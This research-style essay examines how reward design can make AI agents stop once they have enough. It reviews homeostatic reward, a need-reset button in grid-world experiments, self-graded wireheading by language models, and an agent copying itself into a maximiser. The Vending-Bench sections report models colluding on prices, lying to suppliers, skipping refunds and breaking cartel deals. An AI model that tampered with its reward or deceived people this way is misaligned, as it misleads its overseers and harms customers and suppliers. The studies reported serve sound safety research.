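Developers usually can't write a decision rule directly into a trained agent, but they can choose what to reward during training. In reinforcement learning, the agent gradually becomes more likely to take the actions that led to a high total reward. Most methods also *discount* later rewards, counting each one a little less than the same reward now.

A designer who wants an agent to stop once it has enough could therefore reward it for having enough. The best-known way to do this comes from a theory of why animals eat and drink.

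### Reward as relief

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) assign a set point to each of an animal's internal states, such as glucose and body temperature. The *drive* measures the combined distance of these states from their set points. A *homeostatic reward* is the amount by which an action reduces the drive.

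Suppose the shop is six sacks of flour and three boxes of coffee below its set points, and the drive is the sum of the squared gaps, 36 + 9 = 45. Buying two sacks of flour narrows the flour gap from six to four, which gives a reward of 36 − 16 = 20. The next two sacks give a reward of 12, and the two after that give 4. Two more would overshoot the set point and give a reward of −4.

The total reward has a limit, because the drive after one action is also the drive before the next. After the first six sacks, the sum is

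(45 − 25) + (25 − 13) + (13 − 9) = 45 − 9 = 36.

The middle terms cancel, however many there are, which is called *telescoping*. The total reward is therefore the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Since the drive can't fall below zero, the agent can never earn more than 45. It gains nothing by throwing flour away and buying it back. When customers buy flour, the drive rises and the agent loses reward, which it regains by restocking. The limit applies only to reward, so the agent might buy 500 sacks over a year and still earn no more than 45.

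The limit still holds with discounting, because each drive in the middle of the sum first counts against the agent and then, one step later, counts in its favour at a slightly lower weight, so the net effect can only reduce the total. But discounting changes what the agent should do. Without it, an agent that leaves the shop short all week and restocks on Sunday earns as much as one that restocks on Monday. With a discount of 10% a day, restocking fully on Monday earns 45 and waiting until Sunday earns about 24. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, maximizing reward is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of deviations.

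That proof assumes that the animal judges correctly how much an outcome will relieve a need. Animals respond to taste before they digest anything, so the reward depends on an estimate. Saccharin has no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like it because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will relieve their hunger. They also recount an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs. A reward can therefore fail to match how much a need is relieved, even when nobody has interfered with the reward.

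### The case for several set points

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI agents should have many such targets at once. The suggested reward is

−Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

which is a set-point payoff with one weighted term for each goal. Squaring makes one large gap cost more than several small ones, so the agent turns to whichever goal is furthest off. When every goal is close to its target, the agent has little reason to do anything and can sit idle.

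Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept new targets easily, which seems the weakest part of the case. If the owner raises the flour target by five sacks, an agent that had reached the old target now has a drive of 25, so an agent that looked ahead would have a reason to prevent the change. Pihlakas answers that an agent built to expect changing targets has little use for long-range plans, but the post does not settle the details.

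The post lists other unsolved problems. An agent that balanced food and drink at every moment would spend all its time running between them. A target that the agent can't reach would always have the largest gap and could absorb all its effort. Pihlakas also accepts that some means to an end, such as money and guarantees against future risks, may have no natural limit, and recommends diminishing returns for those. This matters for a shop agent because it is most likely to hoard those things.

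One reader objected that such an agent, like a satisficer, could build a maximiser. The reader imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds all effort slightly unpleasant. It could rent a server, copy its own code without the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy build a fortress around the bin. Having other goals wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could pursue them while the copy worked.

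Pihlakas replied that set points are necessary for safety but not sufficient. Making a copy would also have a downside for the first agent, which would have to answer for the copy's side effects, and a properly built copy would have several goals too. This accountability protects only against side effects that affect one of the first agent's own needs, so it wouldn't protect the other bakeries from a helper that bought up all the flour. Another reader supported the design for agents of roughly human ability that can't make large numbers of copies of themselves, which is a more defensible claim.

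### Learning to hold a level

Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built a set of small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle targets at all. In one world, more food is always better. In another, the agent can observe its own food level and loses points whenever the level is too low or too high. They trained agents with three standard methods for about a million steps each, then tested them on new layouts. The table gives average scores:

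| World | Random moves | Best trained agent | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| More food is better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Hold a food level | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Hold food and drink levels | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |

The best trained agents were almost perfect at gathering food without limit, but no better than random at holding a level. The hand-written rules did well, so the task was possible. Even with the same layout in training and testing, the best score for holding a food level rose only to −72.91. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent has learned a set point just because the reward contains one. The low scores don't establish that the agents were seeking more food, since an agent that starves also scores badly, and longer training might help.

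In another world, food grows back only if the agent doesn't eat it too quickly. The hand-written rules covered eating and holding a food level, but this set point for the agent's own needs did not protect the supply. The rules scored 0.64, while random moves scored 9.04 because the random agent took longer to find the food, which gave the food time to spread.

Pihlakas and Pyykkö also plan a test in which an agent can create either well-behaved helpers or runaway optimisers and has to learn to create only the helpers. The test would be directly relevant to the paperclip objection.

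### A button that resets the needs

*Tampering* means changing the signal that measures success instead of doing the task. A capped reward might seem safe from tampering because it limits how much an agent can gain. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this by giving agents a homeostatic reward and a button that reset their needs.

Each agent learned one of two grid tasks, both of which require it to pick up a key and unlock a door. In DoorKey, it must then reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must then pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly until the agent relieved it. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75.

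The button was an action that otherwise did nothing in either task. Pressing it set all three needs to zero, and an agent that pressed it at the start earned 0.75 at once.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its attempts at the end of training. In DoorKey, agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, they solved all 20 runs without it and none of the 20 with it.

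In one DoorKey setting, Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone, and they solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward raised this to 20. Adding the button as well, which let agents fill the satisfaction signal themselves, cut it to 1, fewer than with the task reward alone. Satiation probably had little to do with the improvement to 20. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast, so the benefit seems to have come from rewarding the agent once for picking up the key and once for opening the door.

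Metoyer *pre-registered* 23 hypotheses, writing down predictions before each round of experiments, and reported that 9 failed. Pre-registration makes it harder to present only the flattering results, although the dates of these predictions come from Metoyer's own records.

### Why solving was still worth more

The telescoping limit applies to the button too, so an agent that never finishes the task can't earn more than 0.75 in an attempt. The shortest solution to DoorKey typically takes 17 steps and earns 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98, plus any relief.

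After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. On every DoorKey layout, an agent could earn at least 1.46 after discounting by pressing the button once or twice and then finishing. The trained agents earned only about 0.7. The reward favoured solving the task, but PPO failed to learn to do it.

These agents behaved almost randomly and were not fixated on the button. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in 73% to 92% of attempts but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. When needs grew slowly, they pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Metoyer suspects that near-random behaviour already collects almost all the available relief, and that the frequent small rewards from pressing obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

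Agents could also go wrong without the button. When needs grew faster, many DoorKey agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key. None of 20 did this when each need grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. At a still faster rate, the agents that did this ended with negative reward on average, because the other two needs stayed close to their maximum. The cap didn't prevent this because it limits only gains. In KeyCorridor, agents stopped the behavior as they learned the task.

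### The price of a press

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press in DoorKey:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1, the agents did the task again in all 20 runs, although they learned more slowly than they did without a button. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 runs would succeed.

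A penalty far below 0.75 could be enough to deter the agent from pressing the button. Picking up the key and opening the door would have relieved two of the needs anyway, so pressing mainly brings the reward forward. In a simplified version of the task, the button added only 0.012 to the best possible total, and pressing stopped being worthwhile at a penalty of about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.1 per press, an agent that acted at random for 640 steps would press about 91 times and lose 9.1, to gain at most 0.75.

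The experiments support the narrow conclusion that a limit on reward does not by itself stop a learner from tampering with the measure. The limit removed the incentive to abandon the task, but the agents failed to learn the task anyway. Metoyer used two small grid tasks and one learning method, with almost the same settings throughout. Changing how strongly training encouraged random exploration might have changed the result. The button was also available at every step, which is more access than usual. The 2 in 80 figure is not an estimate of how often a language model trained on such a reward would fail.

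### When the stock record is the reward

A shop agent rewarded for having sufficient stock can tamper with its reward if it can edit the stock record. Suppose the flour target is 20 sacks and the shop has 14. Changing the 14 to 20 earns the same reward as adding six real sacks, but it costs no money and takes effect immediately. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the rule that calculates reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. Editing the stock record changes the information, so locking the reward formula wouldn't prevent it.

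Language models can exploit a measure they control. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) examines two small models that graded their own work. When the grades set the reward, the models inflated them without a matching gain in accuracy, especially on loosely defined tasks such as summarising. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation but left some overconfidence. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might still inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developer deploys it.

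The owner should therefore let the agent read the stock record but not edit it. The till and a scanner at the delivery door can update it. Stock also breaks and goes missing, so the agent needs a way to request a correction, which a person can approve after checking the shelf. The target needs the same protection, because lowering it from 20 sacks to 14 would also close the gap. Reward should depend on deliveries rather than suppliers' confirmations, since otherwise the agent could earn it by using a supplier that confirms every order and delivers nothing.

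If the agent must be able to edit the record, the expected penalty for a false entry has to exceed the gain. If surprise counts catch one false entry in ten, an entry that gains the agent 36 needs a penalty above 360. But Metoyer's agents were penalized immediately for every press, and an agent may learn much less from a penalty that comes weeks later and only one time in ten. Removing the agent's access to the record is probably more reliable.

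Even with an accurate record, the agent could also keep stock sufficient by not selling. Each sale opens a gap between the stock level and its target, and with discounting, the later reward for restocking doesn't quite make up for it. An agent trained only on stock levels would have a reason to raise prices until customers stayed away. Pihlakas's advice to use several goals helps, because an agent also rewarded for sales would lose reward by driving customers away.

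## Language models asked to hold a target

The agents that Pihlakas and Pyykkö trained from scratch were no better at holding a food level than agents that moved at random. An LLM agent starts with an advantage, because its owner can describe the target in words and its training text covers thermostats, diets and stock levels, but it still has to act on the target at every step.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024. Each model attempted four text-only tasks ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At each step, it received the current readings and its latest reward, then replied with one or two whole numbers. Its earlier moves remained in its context, although it needed only the current readings to choose the best move.

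### A supply that grows back

In the first task, the model harvests potatoes from a supply that regrows in proportion to what the model leaves, up to a maximum of 20. The instructions also ask for a steady harvest. In the published log, the remaining potatoes grow by roughly 40% per step. Starting from a full supply, the model could therefore take five potatoes every step, because the remaining 15 would grow back to 20.

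In one run, GPT-4o mini began repeating a cycle of two, three and four potatoes at step 34, when the supply was about 12. It was still repeating the cycle at the end, when the supply was full. Its harvest was unsteady and averaged three potatoes a step when it could have had five. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead took too many potatoes for the supply to recover properly, though it never wiped the supply out.

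### One target, then two

The second task has a set-point payoff. The model tries to keep an internal level near its target by eating from an unlimited supply, and each step follows the rule

new level = old level + amount eaten + random change.

Deviations within a small band around the target are not penalized. The model can't eat a negative amount, so when the level is too high it has to eat nothing and wait. Both models mostly managed this.

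The third task has two such levels, each with a target of 100. They are independent, and the supply of both foods is unlimited, so a model that can hold one level only has to do the same thing twice. But both models failed in some runs, often after a good start. The table shows the clearest published failures from this task and from the fourth, which requires the model to balance two running totals:

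| Task | Model | Trouble starts | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 8 | One level 10,978 above target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | One level 227 above target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | One level 131 above target |
| Balancing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Balancing, with a hint | GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

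Random changes can't explain the first result. In the published logs they never exceed seven units, so they could have added at most about 700 over the whole run. The rest came from the model's own consumption. From step 31 it raised its consumption of the second food by five units at almost every step, and by step 99 it was consuming 325 units at once.

Throughout this run, the model kept the first level within about ten units of its target. In the published moves after step 8, whenever the first level was below target, the model topped it up and ate none of the second food. Otherwise, it ate more of the second food, however high the second level already was. The model was clearly still using the first number, but it seems to have stopped evaluating the option of eating nothing.

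Claude 3.5 Haiku's published failure on this task is much milder. It used only zeros and sevens for a while, and one level drifted about 15 units above target.

### Ten units to divide

In the fourth task, two resources each have a concave payoff with no satiation point. The model can harvest up to ten units per step, divided between them in any proportion. The totals start at 110 and 120, so an agent that balanced them would finish with 615 of each.

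In the Claude run in the table, the model split its harvest fairly evenly at first, then put more and more into the first resource, and from step 11 put everything there. If the reward is the logarithm of each total, an extra unit of the neglected resource was worth seven times as much as an extra unit of the other by the end. The run would still have earned about 75% of the best possible gain, because a logarithmic reward penalizes imbalance only mildly. An owner who looked only at the total reward might therefore not notice the imbalance.

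Pihlakas and Kuriakose also added a sentence to the instructions telling the model that balancing the totals was beneficial. According to the project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, Claude mostly succeeded with this hint and failed without it. One of Claude's runs with the hint ended at 659 and 571, a mild preference rather than a collapse. GPT-4o mini could still fail with the hint, as the last row of the table shows. The original instructions already stated that returns diminish, so the hint only made the implication explicit.

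### Four explanations

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may increasingly copy its own recent moves instead of following its instructions. Language models are trained to continue patterns, and the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy to continue. This would explain the potato cycle and the steady escalation.

A model's tendency to copy its own earlier moves may also explain how some failures start. In the run that went wrong at step 42, the model's previous five moves were all zero for the first food and two or three for the second. The second level was already close to its target, so these moves were unnecessary but did little harm. The model then kept making them in larger amounts. *BioBlue* favours this explanation in the abstract of a later version, but leaves open why the problem appears only with several objectives, since a model with one target also has its own past moves to copy.

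Models may also fall back on maximising when uncertain, perhaps because reinforcement learning usually rewards more of something. A general tendency to maximise fits the evidence poorly, though, because GPT-4o mini took too few potatoes in the first task, and in its worst run it held one level near its target while the other grew out of control.

The third explanation is that the models were trained on separate goals added up with fixed weights. Such training could teach a model to put everything into one goal, as the linear shop agent put its whole budget into advertising. This might explain why the models failed to balance goals, but not why they overshot a target, because the sum of two set-point payoffs still peaks when both levels are on target, and eating too much of one food did nothing for the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also have no direct evidence of how developers combined goals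 when training these two models.

Finally, models may follow their instructions less closely as their histories grow longer. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a position paper, calls this *goal drift* and proposes two control loops, one to keep the agent near its current goal and a slower one to revise the goal if the agent keeps straying. But in BioBlue the context window was far from full and some failures began within a dozen steps, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause, although it might make copying worse.

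### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher could separate three of these explanations by changing the history while keeping the current state the same. Suppose both levels are exactly on target at the start, so the readings give no sign of earlier trouble. The model then continues for 100 steps under one of three conditions. Each explanation predicts something different:

| History shown | If it copies its moves | If it defaults to maximising | If long histories cause drift |
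|---|---|---|---|
| None, at any step | Holds both targets | Runs away | Holds both targets |
| Long, with only correct moves | Mostly holds both targets | Runs away | Runs away |
| Short, with escalating moves | Runs away | Runs away as often as without them | Holds both targets at first |

The predictions for maximising are the least certain, because a model might maximise by default only when something has confused it. Testing the explanation based on fixed weights would require training otherwise identical models, some with fixed weights and some with concave rewards. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, which Pihlakas's group published in December 2025, proposes training with concave rewards.

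Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, lists many related tests, including hiding everything except the latest state, inserting runaway moves into the history, repeating the instructions and rolling the model back to an earlier point. Pihlakas warns that a model with no history could still infer a runaway from a level far above target, so the levels should start on target. Pihlakas also proposes giving "do nothing" a positive description, which would directly test whether the model had stopped considering that option.

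None of these tests has published results, and nobody seems to have rerun BioBlue on a 2026 model. Three Laws, Pihlakas's research collective, has published posts up to July 2026 but no rerun.

### How much BioBlue can show

The published logs show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the excerpts to illustrate failures and reported no overall rates, though they released the raw logs. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, their own account of the project, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models that went wrong usually did not recover.

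They avoid averages because failures start at different steps and can favour either objective, so averaging would hide them. That is a good reason not to publish an average curve, but they could still count failures. The number of runs out of ten that ended more than, say, 50 units above either target would be easy to report and much more useful to an owner than the most dramatic excerpt.

The instructions may also have contributed. They told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which could encourage maximising even though the best rewards came from staying on target. The models also had to answer with bare numbers, so they couldn't work out a move in writing first. A current agent that can reason at length and run code might do much better. BioBlue provides a good reason to test such an agent but doesn't show how it would perform.

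### Five agents and one lake

How much is enough for an agent sometimes depends on what others take. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), in which five LLM agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a shared pasture and a polluted river.

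From a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month forever. If each takes 11 instead, the lake starts the next three months with 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the agents empty it in the fourth month. They catch 195 tons in total, compared with 600 over a year at 10 tons each a month. So even agents that want as many fish as possible need a limit, and setting it slightly too high greatly reduces their total catch.

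Of the 13 models in the main results, eight never made a resource last the full 12 months. Four of those, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the whole resource in the first month of every run. GPT-4o did best, with 8 successes in 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6.

Removing the discussion between agents increased overuse by 22% among the four models that succeeded in more than 10% of runs. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. When asked to choose a catch on its own, even the best model picked a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time.

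Agreements were vulnerable to outsiders. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, successful runs fell from 8 to 5 out of 15. That is a small difference for so few runs, but the average catch per agent also fell by almost half. In one run, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Piatti and colleagues also tested *universalization*, the practice of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a line to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But that amount was the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to calculate it. The improvement may have come more from the number than from the moral reasoning, and testing the question without the number would help separate the two.

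In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiments with three runs per setting. Large models could sustain the lake with or without the added line, while smaller models failed without it. When the researchers mixed models in one group, stronger models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them. The weaker models included GPT-4o mini, which showed runaway behavior in BioBlue. If models tend to copy the moves they see, weaker models could do better alongside stronger ones for the same reason that they do worse after a history of bad moves.

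Later versions change the rules or who makes them. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the discussion and the added line, so any restraint depends on how each agent interprets the state of the pool and past harvests. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) introduces leaders, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool.

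In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents that fish the same lake write and vote on their own laws, which can fine members, move resources between them or expel them. Making laws raised the survival rate of the complete group by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the lake could not feed all five. In that case, the agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those laws down.

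This is less clearly a failure than emptying the lake. An agent may understand that expelling a member would save the others and still refuse, as many designers would want it to. Survival rates alone don't show whether an agent refused for this reason or failed to act on a limit.

### Keeping to a limit for a hundred steps

An agent's ability to state a limit is a poor guide to whether it will keep to it. The betting agents that wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it had the same problem. *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a 2025 paper that Pihlakas and colleagues discuss, calls this the *knowing-doing gap*. In simple games, further training on the models' own reasoning narrowed the gap.

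Models can break even an explicit numerical limit. In *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026), models proposed designs for a vehicle-safety problem and had to keep the values inside a stated range. Llama-3.1-8B went outside it in more than half of its proposals, and Llama-3.1-70B in 6%. Larger models were not always more reliable, since GPT-OSS 120B failed nearly 30% of the time. The models did worse as the range narrowed.

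An agent that eats five units too many once in a hundred steps adds five units to the level, which it can correct by waiting. An agent that treats its last mistake as the pattern to follow, and repeats it at every step, adds 500. A single-decision test can't distinguish these agents, and neither can a ten-step trial if the mistakes start at step 42.

The remedy can be simple when the target is a number. In the vehicle-safety study, software rejected every proposal outside the range and made the model try again. In BioBlue, one line of code that treats each of the two targets as an order-up-to level would solve most of the problem. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues more broadly that an agent's reliability over long tasks depends on the software around the model, which controls what the model sees at each step.

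If a shop's model has to work out the orders itself, the owner should test it on at least two items at once for at least a hundred simulated days and count how many runs end with too much of any item.

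## Language models asked to earn as much as possible

The models in BioBlue had a target and often exceeded it, but most tests of LLM agents that run businesses set no target. The agent's instructions are to earn as much as it can, and models are ranked by how much they earned. These tests are good evidence of how well an agent makes money and what it will do to make it, but much weaker evidence of whether it would ever stop trying to earn more.

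### A year with one vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for one year. The model searches the web for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

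According to the instructions, the agent's primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and the company will judge it only by its final balance. The payoff is therefore linear again. Unsold stock counts for nothing, so a good agent should let its stock run down in the final weeks. Someone who saw only those weeks could mistake this for the behaviour of an agent that had made enough.

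GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead by mid-November with $16,484. The gap is smaller than the ±$1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's average, so the two are roughly level.

Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get low prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. The ranking therefore mostly measures persistence and purchasing skill. A model could be just as strongly disposed to seek profit as the top models and still rank far below them because it overpays for stock.

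*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the original version of the test, notes that it also measures the ability to acquire capital, something an AI would need in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios. This is a reason to track the scores, though a high score doesn't show that a model wants to acquire capital. In that version, every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got caught in a loop. These failures did not cluster around the point where the context window filled up, so a longer memory alone might not stop an agent from forgetting its orders.

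Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, with $9,628, partly because it suspected that it was being tested. It remembered from the benchmark's paper that every product had a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. The model placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It bought little because it distrusted everyone, not because it had decided that it had enough. Andon Labs thought that this timidity explained only part of the low score.

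### What they did for the money

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year with about $8,017, compared with the $5,478 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached. Inc. quotes Andon Labs' list of the methods it used, which include price collusion, lying to suppliers about exclusivity and lying to customers about refunds. In one case, it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. Radio Royal reports that the model praised itself for saving hundreds of dollars by avoiding refunds.

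A refund of $3.50 is about 0.04% of $8,017. It would have mattered much less in December than in January to an agent with a logarithmic payoff, and not at all to an agent whose payoff was capped at $5,000, once its balance was safely above that. Under the payoff that the instructions describe, even the smallest sum is worth keeping.

Andon Labs also runs an arena version, in which several models operate machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. There, Opus 4.6 organised an agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When a rival ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price by 75%.

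In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the arena under human pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

Cheating on the price floor was profitable. Suppose customers want 60 bottles a day and always buy the cheapest. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 20 bottles and makes a profit of $13 a day. A machine that charges $2.14 sells all 60 and makes $38.40 a day until the others respond. If they match its price, it makes $12.80 a day from then on, only 20 cents less than before it cheated. An agent for which $13 a day was enough would have had no reason to cheat, though it might still have had a reason to propose the price floor.

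Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in this contest, Sol broke two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler to its rivals. But breaking the most deals did not bring in the most money. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. (The $11,182 that Vending Times gives for Opus 5 is its average when it ran a machine alone.)

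Some later models behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. At ten sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each would come to more than $1,200 over a year.

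Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This is a sensible rule, because models misremember prices constantly. The table combines these findings with the models' average balances from running a machine alone:

| Model | Average final balance | Lies to suppliers | Price agreements with rivals |
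|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None | None reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | None |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None reported | None reported |

Astra earned more than any of the models that lied, so high earnings don't require misconduct. But misconduct may still have raised the earnings of a particular model. Andon Labs titled its May 2026 post on an earlier model *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance*. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and it no longer lied about refunds as they had. Its lower earnings may have had another cause, since at its highest effort setting it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

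Telling an agent how much is enough could remove its motive for misconduct only once it had that much. The lie about the $1.00 soda came on day 6, when the agent can't have had much more than its original $500. An agent with a target of $5,000 would have had the same reason to lie that day as an agent with no target. It could even have had a stronger reason if the target were a threshold it might miss. A target of $5,000 might have made a difference on day 200, when Opus 5.5 told another supplier a set of invented prices.

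### Following orders

An agent told to maximise its balance may also be disposed to accumulate money, but its balance isn't evidence of this, because an agent that was only following the instruction would reach the same figure.

Some of these tests used forceful instructions. Radio Royal notes that Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it takes. The reference page *Andon Labs* quotes a threat, in an arena prompt used with Claude Mythos Preview, to shut down all but the most profitable agents at the end of the year. Under that prompt, an agent also needs money to stay in operation, and no fixed amount is enough because the amount needed depends on what its rivals earn.

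Obedience explains much less about the misconduct. The models all had the same prompt, which can explain why they all kept trying to earn more, but not why Opus 5 joined a cartel in every arena game and Opus 5.5 in none. Those differences must come mostly from the models, or from the rivals each one happened to face.

Evidence on the size of the differences between models is limited. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to form cartels, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

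In its reasoning, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation. A model that believes it is playing a game may behave better with real customers, just as people who bluff at poker can be honest elsewhere. But a model that is used to finding excuses could also find one in a real shop. Fable 5.2 became too cautious when it suspected a test, so this suspicion doesn't push all models in the same direction.

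The Vending-Bench simulation may also make lying unusually profitable. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) point out in *CEO-BENCH* that a language model plays the suppliers and can reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe.

The best way to tell whether a model pursues maximum profit out of obedience or disposition would be to give the same model the same shop with milder instructions. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran an office vending machine, comes close to testing a milder prompt, but too many other conditions differed. The agent was told to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, according to Anthropic's account of the project's second phase, which used newer models, revised instructions and more tools. Those losses, made by an older model selling to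 its owner's colleagues, don't show how Opus 5 would have behaved if Andon Labs had asked it for a reasonable profit.

### A million dollars and 500 days

In *CEO-Bench*, an agent runs a larger business, a fictional software company called NovaMind, for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds at the end. It goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The agent can write code, query a database of 19 tables and use 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. It has fewer opportunities to profit by talking, because fixed rules, rather than another language model, decide almost everything customers do.

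The simulator's customers fall into 26 groups, each with its own maximum price and minimum acceptable quality. The agent isn't told these limits and has to infer them from sales, cancellations and social media posts. Its choices also have delayed effects. For example, money spent on development may take weeks to reduce cancellations.

Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than the original $1 million, and none of them did so consistently over three runs. Most other models often went bankrupt. A program that followed fixed rules, without a language model, beat every model.

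Chen and colleagues also reviewed the agents' actions. Fable 5 kept changing its strategy until late in the run. Opus 4.8 tried many things early, built up a cash reserve and then became more passive. It gained more customers than Fable 5 at first, but had none by the middle of the simulation. Opus 4.7 turned even earlier to cutting costs and preserving cash.

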